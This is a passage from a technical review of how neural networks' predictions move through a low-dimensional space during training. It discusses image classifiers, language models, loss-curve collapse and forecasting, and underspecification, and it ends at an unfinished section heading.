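The CIFAR-10 networks predict probabilities and train with cross-entropy, while the linear calculation uses squared error. With squared error, each pattern shrinks by the same factor at every step, but the cross-entropy gradient weakens as the network becomes confident. On a single example, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls only in proportion to $1/t$, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps. Under cross-entropy, the patterns also stop shrinking independently, because the effect of a change in the network's outputs depends on the probabilities it already gives.

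The distance measure depends on the loss function. InPCA and ordinary PCA agree for numerical predictions with Gaussian noise, so ordinary PCA is appropriate for the linear calculation. Class probabilities have a curved geometry, which gives the CIFAR-10 embedding its time-like coordinate. The linear calculation has only positive eigenvalues, so it cannot account for that coordinate or predict the explained stress of 76%. The low dimensionality depends less on the choice of distance, since ordinary PCA also found it for the deep networks.

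Checkpoint spacing also affects the comparison. The linear calculation weights every step equally, so slow patterns, whose scatter is small but lasting, contribute as much as fast ones. The CIFAR-10 checkpoints give more weight to early training. Recording the linear model at evenly spaced values of log time would largely remove the flat stretch in its initial-weight term, because slow patterns would no longer add thousands of nearly identical late checkpoints. The predicted rise in dimension with longer training may therefore be hard to see in the deep-network data.

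The most serious difference is that $K$ stays fixed in a linear model, while a deep network changes its internal features as it learns. Mao takes a step towards this case with a linear network of two layers, which predicts $u^\top v x$. The function is still linear in the input, but its residuals now follow a kernel that depends on the weights:

$$K_{ij} = (vx_i)\cdot(vx_j) + \lVert u\rVert^2\, x_i\cdot x_j.$$

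This kernel can change during training even if the two layers start out balanced, meaning that $vv^\top = uu^\top$, although Mao states that it stays constant in that case. Balance only makes the layers grow together. For example, if each layer has one weight that starts at 0.1, and the input and target are both 1, the kernel is $u^2 + v^2$. It grows from 0.02 to 2 by the time the product of the weights reaches the target, so learning speeds up a hundredfold while the layers stay balanced. The fixed-kernel calculation can therefore fail even for a very simple two-layer network.

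The approximation is better for very wide networks with suitable starting weights, because their features barely change during training. Some theories divide training into a stage in which the network learns features and a later one in which it fits the labels with those features almost fixed. The linear calculation could describe the later stage, but it wouldn't explain where the features come from.

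Some evidence suggests that a network's sensitivity to its weights reflects the structure of the data. *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?* (Yang, Mao and Chaudhari, 2022) proved that the traces of the Fisher information matrix and the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss, are at most a constant times the trace of the data's correlation matrix. A trace is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, so this result limits their total but not how quickly they decay. Mao's thesis bounds the individual eigenvalues for single layers, but that bound divides the decay rate by the width of the next layer, which makes it very weak for wide networks.

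The measurements are more encouraging than these bounds. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues of the data and of the trained network's Fisher matrix have similarly long tails. Mao also found that the Fisher spectrum kept roughly the same shape throughout training, although the initial eigenvalues had to be multiplied by 1,000 to fit on the same plot as the later ones. The eigenvectors, which determine which patterns a model learns first, could still have changed.

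The labels can change the spectrum as well. Mao trained a fully connected network on MNIST with increasing shares of random labels. The inputs stayed the same, but the Fisher spectrum at the end of training became less sloppy as the share increased. This could not happen in a linear model, because $K$ does not depend on the labels.

Linear models and deep networks also differ in how they learn random labels. Linear models with the same fixed kernel and small initial weights all learn a given set of labels along nearly the same path, even if the labels are random. But when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled photographs of small mammals, each network learned the photographs in a different order. Batch noise could explain some of that difference. Networks may also develop similar features when the labels follow the content of the pictures, and less similar ones when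 they have to memorise the labels. The linear calculation can't represent this because its kernel is fixed, so it better explains why runs with the same kernel stay close together than why different networks would develop similar kernels.

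## Other tasks, other ways of learning, and language models

The networks in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments all learned to predict the same labels for the same pictures, so part of their agreement came from a shared target. In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on different tasks, in some cases without labels, and compared them using the same distance, progress measure and InPCA. Their team overlaps heavily with the one behind the CIFAR-10 study.

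### Giving different tasks the same labels

A network trained on ImageNet's 118 dog classes returns 118 probabilities per picture, while one trained on all of ImageNet returns 1,000. Their predictions lie in different spaces, so comparing them requires a shared list of classes.

Ramesh and colleagues do this by replacing the last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, called features, and the last layer scores each class by how well these features line up with that class's weights. The new weights for class $c$ are simply the average direction of the features of pictures in that class:

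$$w_c = \frac{h_c}{\lVert h_c\rVert}, \qquad h_c = \sum_{x \text{ in class } c} \varphi(x).$$

This technique, called imprinting, needs no further training. It lets a network trained only on dogs classify guitars if its features for different guitars are similar to each other and different from its features for other objects. The distance between a dog network and a guitar network depends on which one is mapped to the other's classes, so Ramesh and colleagues map every network to the combined set of classes, such as all of ImageNet.

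Imprinting changes what a point in prediction space means. The dog network never learned to predict guitars, so its position shows how well its features separate the thousand classes, given labelled examples of each. The new last layers also remove some differences between networks. For instance, two networks whose features differ only by a rotation make identical predictions after imprinting.

### How much one task teaches about another

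The main experiment used six tasks, including all of ImageNet, a random third of its classes, vertebrates, dogs, and a group called "instruments" that contains vehicles, devices and clothing. Ramesh and colleagues trained five ResNet-50s on each task and saved 61 checkpoints per run, 1,830 in total. They then added 600 points from the tasks' average trajectories. They measured distances on test images, except in the meta-learning experiments.

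| Networks in the embedding | Explained stress, three coordinates |
|---|---|
| Six ImageNet tasks | 80.02% |
| ImageNet tasks from different groups of animals and artifacts | 78.72% |
| Supervised and meta-learning on CIFAR-10 | 40.96% |

Ramesh and colleagues sometimes describe the 80% as the share of pairwise distances preserved, but their formula computes explained stress, which can be much higher. A quarter of the points in that embedding are averages over seeds, which probably raises the score a little because averaging removes some of the scatter between runs.

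The high score is still informative because the networks learned different things. Training on dogs alone produced 63% as much progress on all of ImageNet as training on every class did. Dogs make up only 12% of the classes, so most of this progress must come from features that also help with other classes. Training on the random third of the classes produced 92% as much. Diverse classes therefore help more than closely related ones, though the random set had nearly three times as many classes.

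Ramesh and colleagues compared tasks using WordNet, a database of words arranged by meaning that ImageNet takes its classes from. The trajectories for instruments and conveyances were closer to each other than to those for animals. Among the animals, dogs, reptiles and birds were closer to one another than to invertebrates. Training on related categories therefore tends to produce related predictions. However, some tasks should be fairly close in any case because one contains the other. Dogs are vertebrates, for example, so the dog and vertebrate tasks share training pictures.

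The trajectories separate gradually. Up to a progress of about 0.25, the vertebrate networks were no farther from the conveyance networks than networks trained on all of ImageNet were. Early training seems to produce features useful for many kinds of object, and later training makes them more specific to the task.

These results extend the claim of a low-dimensional training manifold to different image tasks. They do not show that different architectures share that manifold across tasks, because every ImageNet run used a ResNet-50.

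### Meta-learning leaves the path

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt to new tasks from a few examples. In the episodic version, each batch is a classification task with only a few of the classes, and the number of classes is called the "way". The network averages the features of some labelled pictures from each class and uses these averages to classify the other pictures in the batch.

On CIFAR-10, five-way learning followed a trajectory similar to ordinary supervised learning, but two-way learning did not. Ramesh and colleagues measured each trajectory's length by adding up the square roots of the Bhattacharyya distances between successive points, since these distances behave like squared lengths. The two-way trajectory was about 40 times as long as the supervised one. Different two-way runs also deviated from their average trajectory by almost its full length.

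This explains the low score of 40.96%. Each two-way batch trains the network to separate only two classes, and the next batch may use two others, so the predictions can swing back and forth in many directions. This result is a clear exception to Ramesh and colleagues' claim that low-dimensional manifolds appear in all their experiments. Their conclusion that meta-learning and supervised learning eventually fit similar models holds for five-way learning, but the two-way networks ended farther from truth and did not reach good test accuracy on all ten classes.

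The exception helps the original finding in one respect, because it shows that natural images alone do not guarantee a high score. The networks all trained on CIFAR-10 images, but the score fell by half when the training objective changed from batch to batch.

### Learning with few labels or none

Contrastive learning uses no labels. It makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both versions similar features and different pictures dissimilar features. Semi-supervised learning uses labels for a small part of the data. Ramesh and colleagues compared supervised learning on CIFAR-10 with two methods that use no labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and with FixMatch, which had labels for 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures.

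They report that all the trajectories resemble the supervised one. FixMatch's trajectory differs at first, perhaps because its few labelled images dominate early training, but later moves closer to the supervised one. After imprinting, SimCLR classified 87% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about 7% below a typical supervised network.

The distances support a weaker conclusion than the plots do. Ramesh and colleagues divide the distance between two average trajectories by the typical radius of the tubes around them, where the radius is the distance from the average to the farthest seed. A ratio below 1 means that the tubes overlap. For SimCLR and supervised learning on all of CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 20, which Ramesh and colleagues call "quite close", but the gap is large compared with the differences between seeds. In the supervised CIFAR-10 experiments, the distance between trajectories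 of different configurations was typically only about three times the median distance from a run to its average.

SimCLR networks resembled each other more. Ramesh and colleagues trained them on three pairs of classes: airplanes and automobiles, birds and cats, and ships and trucks. The three trajectories stayed close together, and they also stayed near the trajectory of SimCLR trained on all ten classes until progress reached about 0.4. The trajectory of a supervised network trained on two classes was much farther away. This makes sense because contrastive training doesn't use class labels, so the network has to learn more general features.

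Fine-tuning, which continues training on a new task, moved networks less the longer they had already trained. Ramesh and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks from different stages of training and fine-tuned them to distinguish either airplanes from automobiles or birds from cats. Networks from early stages moved far from the ordinary path, and some lost progress on the full set of classes. A fully trained network barely moved. Both tasks were fairly easy for it, because a network that has fitted all of CIFAR-10 has already learned to tell these classes apart. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar classes could move it much farther.

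### What changes for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Each stretch of preceding text corresponds to an image in image classification, and each possible token corresponds to a class, so the Bhattacharyya distance applies directly.

The number of possible tokens makes the calculation larger but still feasible. With 50,000 tokens and 10,000 stretches of text, prediction space has about 500 million dimensions, ten times as many as in the ImageNet experiment. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that predicting the next five words would give about $10^{20}$ possible outputs, far too many to list, but comparing predictions one token at a time avoids this problem. The random compression that preserved the ImageNet embeddings might reduce the computation further.

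Models with different tokenisers are harder to compare because they divide text into different tokens, so their predictions cover different lists of classes. One can instead compare the probabilities they give to whole texts, but this discards their predictions for continuations that did not occur.

A deeper problem is that the true probabilities of the next word are unknown. Suppose that after "a cup of", the next word is tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and water 20%. A perfect model would predict these probabilities. A corpus records only the word that followed, so treating that word as certain puts the truth at the wrong point in prediction space. Even the perfect model would have an average loss of 1.03 on this example and would be about 0.51 from that supposed truth. Its progress would generally stop short of 1, at a value that depends on how predictable the text is.

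Researchers cannot find the correct probabilities by counting either, because most long stretches of text occur only once. They can estimate a limit on the loss. Kishino and colleagues use the lowest loss among their models, which puts the uncertainty in their texts at no more than about 0.71 bits per byte. This single number covers all the texts together, so it does not locate the true distribution in prediction space. Without that point, researchers cannot draw the geodesic from ignorance to truth or measure progress as defined for the picture classifiers.

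Language models also usually see each training text only once, so they aren't forced to agree on it the way image classifiers are when they fit their training labels. They are therefore better compared with image classifiers on test images, where different architectures followed different branches.

### A common early route through word frequencies

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave an early sign of a shared path. It applied ordinary PCA to the losses of several transformers on individual tokens during training. The trajectories turned while the models were becoming much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The trajectory of a one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads (the internal parts that continue a repeated pattern), did not turn. A bend in a PCA plot can be an artifact, but an artifact should have affected the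 one-layer model too.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, made a much broader comparison, analysing 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. To compare architectures, they trained 18 small models, using six seeds for each of three architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV). Mamba and RWKV process text by updating a running summary of it instead of using a transformer's attention. All 18 models used the same tokeniser, and models with the same seed saw the same texts in the same order.

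For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the log-probability of about 78,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. They tried to predict these values from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in the corpus, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding text.

Every model went through the same phases, though the timing varied. Its predictions first came to depend on word frequency. They then depended less on frequency and more on the preceding four words, and finally the changes slowed. Larger models moved farther from simple word frequencies. The three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities at the peak of the frequency phase, and at least half at all later checkpoints.

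If three fixed lists of numbers and a constant can reproduce most of a checkpoint's log-probabilities, the checkpoint lies near a four-dimensional set in the space of those log-probabilities. This description is good early in training, but later it leaves out up to half of the variance. The regressions alone don't show whether models share the remaining variance.

A second result suggests that the small models do share much of it. From step 80 onwards, their log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 across both seeds and architectures. If the three quantities explained 70% of the variance in two of these models, and the explained parts matched perfectly, the remainders would still need a correlation of at least 0.77 to bring the total to 0.93, so the models would agree on much more than these simple statistics.

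Two models' predictions can still differ greatly at a correlation of 0.93. If the log-probabilities of different words have a standard deviation of 3, two models with this correlation typically differ by a factor of about three in the probability they give to a word. Correlation also ignores differences in overall confidence. The architectural comparison covers only models with 130 to 169 million weights, trained for 4,000 steps on about two billion tokens. It is good evidence that these models follow a similar path early in training, but it does not measure how far apart their paths are.

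### Seeds that converge and then separate

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured that distance for models that differ only in their seed. They used five seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. For 4,662 positions in held-out text, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' full next-token distributions. The average divergence changed in four phases:

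| Training steps | Models' predictions | Distance between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly uniform | Changes little |
| 16 to 256 | Approach word frequencies | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Become better at using earlier text | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest |

Models trained from different seeds are therefore closest when they predict little more than word frequencies, which are the same for every model trained on the same corpus. They then learn to use context in different ways, even though the loss keeps falling. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began.

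In the image classifiers, by contrast, the spread between seeds hardly changed during training. Part of this difference may arise because the language models were compared at equal steps rather than equal progress. But differences in timing can't easily explain why the smallest language models stay apart for the rest of training. The learning rate also rises gradually during the early steps, which Fehlauer and colleagues warn could affect the phases.

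Predictions for common words and for function words such as "the" become fairly stable across seeds, but predictions for rare words differ more after training than before. The predictions were similar at first only because the models had not learned anything yet and gave every word nearly the same probability.

The high correlations that Michaelov and colleagues found are compatible with this divergence. Nearly every model gives common words much higher probabilities than rare ones, so their correlation stays high even when models disagree considerably about a particular word. KL divergence measures those disagreements directly.

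Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases when they tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences. They also found the last two phases in MultiBERT, a family of models that fill in missing words, but its public checkpoints start too late to show the first two. The four phases are therefore not specific to one test, though all these comparisons use seeds of the same architecture.

### Mapping language models by the texts they predict

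Comparing models with different tokenisers requires another method. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, represented each of 1,018 models by the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to 10,000 texts. If $\ell_i(x)$ is the log-probability of text $x$ under model $i$, then

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j) \approx \operatorname{Var}\big(\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)\big),$$

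where the variance is over the texts. To see why, call the difference in log-probability δ. When δ is small, the requirement that both sets of probabilities add up to one makes the average of δ, taken under model $j$, about minus half the average of δ². Taking the average under model $i$ instead adds about one whole average of δ². The KL divergence is therefore about half the average of δ², and this is almost half the variance because the average of δ is itself very small.

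The approximation assumes that both models are close to the true distribution of the texts. That is reasonable for two good, fully trained models but not for a model that has barely begun training, so the approximation is least reliable near ignorance.

Oyama and colleagues found that 42 dimensions contain 90% of the variance among the models and 82 contain 95%, far fewer than the 1,017 dimensions that 1,018 points could need. But many popular models are adapted from the same few originals, such as Llama and Mistral, so the result describes a population of related models. It also does not test whether they followed the same path during training, because the study compared only finished models.

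Their coordinates also leave out each model's average log-probability, which is the negative of its loss. In the CIFAR-10 embedding, the longest direction roughly followed the loss. The 42 dimensions therefore describe how models differ apart from the direction in which training probably moves them most.

Kishino and colleagues used this method on their Pythia checkpoints and found that the distances between models at the end of training depended more on size than on seed. The distance grew with the difference in size. The model with 410 million weights was 0.28 bits per byte from the one with 1 billion, 1.0 from the one with 2.8 billion and 1.7 from the one with 6.9 billion. The approximation is meant for models that are close together, so the larger values are better for ranking the differences than for measuring them.

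These distances do not rule out a shared path, because a small model might finish at a point that a larger one passed earlier. One could test this by finding the large-model checkpoint closest to the final small model. If the distance between them were no larger than the distance between seeds, the two models would probably share at least that part of the path.

Kishino and colleagues also measured how far models moved in weight space and prediction space late in training, using the squared distance from a starting checkpoint. In weight space, this distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps since the checkpoint, as in a random walk. For the log-probabilities, it grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps produced only 1.6 times the squared distance. The exponent for the log-probabilities ranged from 0.15 for the smallest model to 0.33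 for the largest.

The predictions settle while the weights keep drifting, which fits the general case for studying outputs instead of weights. Kishino and colleagues convert the exponents into fractal dimensions of about 2 for the path in weight space and 10 for the path in prediction space. Fractal dimension measures how rough a path is, so the higher value does not mean that the predictions need more coordinates. An ordinary random walk has a fractal dimension of 2 even when it spreads over a thousand directions. Small random fluctuations around slowly changing predictions could also produce a low exponent.

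For fine-tuned language models, Kishino and colleagues found a median distance of 0.40 bits per byte from the original model. Random pairs of models of the same type were 0.95 apart, and pairs drawn from all types were 2.2 apart. Fine-tuning therefore usually leaves a model near where it started, but these measurements cover only the models before and after fine-tuning, not the path between them. None of these language-model studies measured the path during reinforcement learning.

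### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have applied InPCA to checkpoints from language-model pretraining. Liu and colleagues kept the weights fixed, and the transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* learned to solve regression problems, not to predict text.

Of the studies above, only that of Ramesh and colleagues directly tests for a low-dimensional training manifold as Mao and colleagues define it, and it uses images. The language studies test parts of the claim. Michaelov and colleagues compared architectures but measured correlation instead of distance. Fehlauer and colleagues measured distance between full predictions but varied only the seed within each model size. Oyama and colleagues counted dimensions but used finished models. Kishino and colleagues followed training, but only within the Pythia family.

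The 18 small models that Michaelov and colleagues released would allow a more direct test without any new training. The models share a tokeniser, so one could calculate the Bhattacharyya distances between their full next-token predictions and count how many InPCA coordinates the pooled checkpoints need. Comparing trajectories at equal loss instead of equal progress would avoid having to define truth. One should also compare the checkpoints after the word-frequency stage separately, because earlier agreement may reflect little more than the common words in the corpus.

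Another option is to use a trained model as the end point. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences* takes a step in this direction.

The 2026 paper uses log-likelihood vectors to choose a mixture of training data that should bring a model closer to a target model. Progress towards the target would be well defined, but it would depend on which target was chosen.

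## What the shared path lets one predict

Before training a network, one might want to forecast its average loss, its predictions on examples like those it will train on, its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or how it computes its answers. The loss is the easiest of these to forecast, but it is the least informative because networks with the same loss can make quite different predictions.

The shared path is direct evidence only about predictions, and therefore losses, on the examples researchers used to measure it. Forecasts about unfamiliar inputs or internal computation need further evidence.

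### Loss curves that line up

Researchers could already forecast losses without looking at prediction space. Within a family of similar architectures, the final loss follows a power law in computation, data and network size, so small runs indicate what loss a larger one will reach. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that no theory can yet reliably derive the exponents from the data and the architecture, so researchers have to fit them to finished runs.

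Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar regularity in the whole loss curve. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million weights to predict the next token in generated pictures or in records of chess games. Each size trained for its compute-optimal length, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. They then rescaled each curve:

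$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x\,t^*) - L_0}{L(t^*) - L_0}.$$

Here $t^*$ is the full length of training, $x$ is the fraction completed, and $L_0$ is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model or long the training. The rescaled curves for all model sizes nearly coincided, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

Power laws can explain this when the learning rate is constant. Suppose the loss after $t$ tokens for a network with $p$ weights is

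$$L(t,p) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu},$$

in units that absorb any constant factors. Longer training reduces the second term, and a larger network reduces the third. The amount of computation is proportional to $t \times p$, and the best way to spend it keeps the two terms in the fixed ratio $r = \nu/\mu$. The rescaled curve is then $(r x^{-\mu} + 1)/(r+1)$, which is the same for every size.

For example, suppose both terms end at 0.4 for a small network and at 0.2 for a large one, and μ is 0.5. A quarter of the way through training, the term for training length is twice its final value. The small network's removable loss is then 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is 1.5 times its final value of 0.8. The large network's is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, also 1.5 times its final value. If the large network trained longer, so that its training-length term ended at 0.1, the ratio would be 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, and its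 curve would be lower than the small network's. Qiu and colleagues saw this shift on the chess data when they increased training length too quickly with network size.

The agreement was even closer when the learning rate fell to zero during training. For as much as the last half of training, the rescaled curves for models of different sizes differed less than the unscaled curves for one model size trained with different seeds. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each curve is divided by its own final value and so ends at 1. But with a constant learning rate, the same division left differences about as large as the seed noise for most of training.

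The rescaled curves can also show differences that don't appear in the final losses. In one test, Qiu and colleagues gave fully connected networks of different widths the same learning rate instead of adjusting it by a standard rule. The curves separated even at small sizes, where the two methods gave nearly identical final losses.

Collapse describes only how fast the loss falls. The derivation uses no other property of the predictions, so two networks could have the same rescaled loss curve and still get different examples wrong. Neither collapse nor a shared path in prediction space guarantees the other.

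The loss is also much more repeatable than the predictions. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports the loss on new text for language models with 35 and 50 million weights, trained with three or four seeds per setting. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 to 0.036, while the average loss ranged from about 6.3 to 2.9 depending on the number of passes over the training data. In the best settings, the standard deviation was less than 0.1% of the loss.

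Entire loss curves are similarly repeatable. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs of a model with 124 million weights, and judging from its figures, changing the seed moved the loss curve by only about 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that the full predictions of language models with different seeds can diverge while their losses keep falling. A good forecast of the loss may therefore leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined.

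### Forecasting a large run from a small one

Collapse offers a way to forecast a large run. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested it on larger language models at the chip company Cerebras. They found that curves collapse across sizes if three things match:

- the number of training tokens per weight;
- the learning-rate schedule, as a function of the fraction of training completed;
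- the timescale $\tau = B/(\eta\lambda D)$, where $B$ is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The timescale is the fraction of the training run over which the optimiser, AdamW, effectively averages its updates. A short timescale lowers the loss quickly at first but leaves more noise from the random batches.

With these settings roughly matched, the curves of models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights nearly coincided, although the largest model took about 1,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. The published curves of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, do not coincide, because the models differed in both timescale and tokens per weight. Whether loss curves coincide therefore depends partly on how the developer scales up a recipe.

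To make a forecast, one fully trains a small model with the three settings of the planned large run, then trains the large model part of the way. The forecast is the final loss that best aligns the large model's partial curve with the small model's rescaled curve. Suppose the small model's loss at 30% of training was 1.15 times its final loss. If the large model's loss at the same stage is 2.76, the forecast for its final loss is 2.76/1.15 = 2.40. In practice, the method fits a whole stretch of the curve, which reduces the effect of noise at any one point.

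Bergsma and colleagues used such forecasts to choose the strength of weight decay. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, they could stop the trial runs after 30% of training and still choose a setting about as good as the best. For one with 3.3 billion weights, 10% was enough. For the smaller model, choosing the run with the lowest loss so far failed. However, ranking a few settings is easier than forecasting an exact loss, because errors that affect all the runs equally do not change the ranking.

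The method also helped the team find a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes. In one run with 1.8 billion weights, the ordinary loss curve rose clearly only after 90% of training. Comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the run had begun to deviate at about 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware.

Different rescalings worked best in the two studies. Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting the irreducible loss, which their derivation requires. Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything. The power-law argument therefore doesn't fully explain why the larger models' curves line up.

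*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast training runs. In its illustrated example, Claude Opus 5 received the first 20% of a small model's loss curve, along with the model's settings and training code. Its average error on the later losses was 0.045, compared with 0.58 when it had only the curve and 1.24 for a forecast that repeated the last observed loss. This is only one run, but it suggests that language models can forecast much more accurately from an early loss curve when they also have the settings and code.

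### Forecasting with the path itself

None of these methods uses the shared path in prediction space, and no one seems to have published a forecast that does. One could try it with the small and large ResNets, which follow similar paths at different speeds. One would train the small network with several seeds and average its predictions at each level of progress, then train the large network briefly to measure its speed and extrapolate to estimate its progress at a later time. The forecast for the large network would be the small network's average predictions at that level of progress.

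Such a forecast would give a probability for every class on every picture, which is much more information than the loss. On training pictures, its error might be around 0.1 in Bhattacharyya distance, the typical gap between runs of similar convolutional networks, so it could be badly wrong about some pictures. It would be most reliable for pictures that nearly every network learns easily and least reliable for those on which networks' predictions differ.

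The forecast would be harder for test images. The small ResNet finishes training with a much higher test error than the large one, so its path ends before the part most worth forecasting. Extending the path would require assuming which mistakes the large network corrects next. A fair test would also have to compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as the average prediction for each class at the expected loss.

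The path's low dimension may make training simpler than theory implies, as Mao and colleagues suggest, but it does not directly provide a faster training method, because knowing the next point on the path does not provide the weights that would produce it. Describing the path also requires finished training runs and the correct labels. *AI's Learning Path*, a Neuroscience News article about the finding, calls an algorithm that could consistently find the path from a handful of inputs "an unresolved challenge".

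### How much the training data determine

Language models provide a larger test of whether architecture or data determines the outcome. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted more than 6,000 checkpoints by their losses on different sets of text, for example with loss on general web text on one axis and loss on the correct answers to test questions on the other. Each pair of losses is a very coarse summary of a checkpoint's position in prediction space.

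As a model trains, its checkpoints trace a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}},$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on general text, $E_{\text{val}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and $K$ and κ come from fitting the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

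Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing a transformer (Llama) with Mamba made very little difference. Model size, context length and optimiser settings also had little effect, and the tokeniser usually had only a small one. A larger model or a longer run therefore mostly moves a checkpoint further along the same curve.

This fits the behaviour of the small and large ResNets and extends the idea to two very different language architectures, but in much less detail. The language models' test losses are averages over many questions, so two models on the same curve could still answer different questions correctly. Such averages can hide important differences between architectures, since architecture was the main factor that separated the image classifiers' full predictions.

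Some published models fell on noticeably different curves from the study's own models, even though they had the same architecture and training data. This may be because the published models used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. The fitted formula was also less accurate for some models early in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not train every combination of data, tokeniser and architecture, so their comparisons might miss cases where the effect of one depends on another.

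### Inputs unlike the training data

Two networks can follow the same path on the training examples and still behave differently on other inputs. Take a linear model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose that the correct output is $x_1$ and that $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The gradient for $w_2$ is then always zero, so training never changes $w_2$. If two runs start with $w_1 = 0$ but different values of $w_2$, they give the same output on every training example at every step, and both end with $w_1 = 1$. Their outputs still differ on any input where $x_2$ is not zero.

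But suppose $w_2$ started at 0.3 in one run and at −0.4 in the other. On a new input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the trained models return 1.3 and 0.6. An ordinary test set would not reveal the difference if $x_2$ were zero there too. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and objective allow several solutions that a test on similar data cannot distinguish.

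A similar problem could arise with pictures. If every boat in a data set is on water, one classifier could recognise the boats' shape and another the water, yet both could give the same probabilities for every picture in the set. They might disagree about a boat on a trailer. Training choices that barely affect the path on the data set could also matter more for such a picture. In the linear example, weight decay would gradually shrink $w_2$ and bring the two models' answers closer together.

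Networks that look alike on one set of examples can differ on another. The AllCNN networks that had first learned random labels came close to the ordinary path on the training images but ended with higher test error. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that two models with the same loss on general web text could have quite different losses on test questions if they had trained on different data.

A model's training loss can mislead in the same way. When Bergsma and colleagues trained models on 234 tokens per weight, the larger models' training loss fell below the common curve late in training. Their loss on new text stayed close to the forecast, so the training loss alone made them look better than they were.

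Networks can also agree on inputs they have never seen. Simon and colleagues describe convolutional and transformer image generators that turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They take this as evidence that the two architectures have similar inductive biases, meaning they tend to prefer the same solutions when the data allow several. One therefore has to check whether underspecification occurs, and the linear example does not show how common it is in large networks.

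Average accuracy is a poor way to check whether networks agree on unusual pictures. If one kind of picture makes up 1% of a test set, one network could classify all of those pictures correctly and another none, and this would change their total accuracy by only one percentage point. It would be better to compare the networks' predictions on those pictures separately. The Bhattacharyya distance between two networks can be computed without labels, so researchers could use it to measure how much predictions on unfamiliar, unlabelled pictures differ between seeds. A large distance would show that the training recipe alone does not determine the predictions. Networks can also agree on wrong answers, so a small distance would not show that the predictions are correct.

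### Different workings behind the same outputs

Two networks can produce the same outputs but differ internally. Suppose two two-layer linear networks each compute $uvx$, and the input and target are both 1. One starts with $u = v = 0.447$ and the other with $u = 2$ and $v = 0.1$, so both initially output 0.2. If the training steps are small, both outputs rise steadily to 1, so the networks follow the same path in prediction space, though at different speeds.

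The two copies end with different weights because gradient descent with small steps leaves $u^2 - v^2$ unchanged. The first ends with both weights at 1, and the second with $u \approx 2.06$ and $v \approx 0.49$. Both networks now give the same output for every input, not just the training example. But how quickly further training changes the output depends on $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for the first copy and about 4.5 for the second. If the target changed, the second network would begin to adapt more than twice as fast as the first.

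Simon and colleagues describe related conservation laws for deeper networks, though ordinary training with random batches breaks them slightly. Traces of the starting weights can therefore persist in a trained network even if its predictions do not reveal them. Such differences could help explain how optimisers leave networks with similar accuracy but different responses to later training, as Pascanu and colleagues argue.

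Networks often develop similar internal signals. Simon and colleagues review studies that found such similarities across random starts, widths and architectures, and in some comparisons the similarity increased with size and performance. They also warn that the extent of this convergence is uncertain and depends heavily on how it is measured. Networks that follow the same path in prediction space may or may not have similar internal signals, so finding out requires looking inside them.

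### Foreseeable training and shared mistakes

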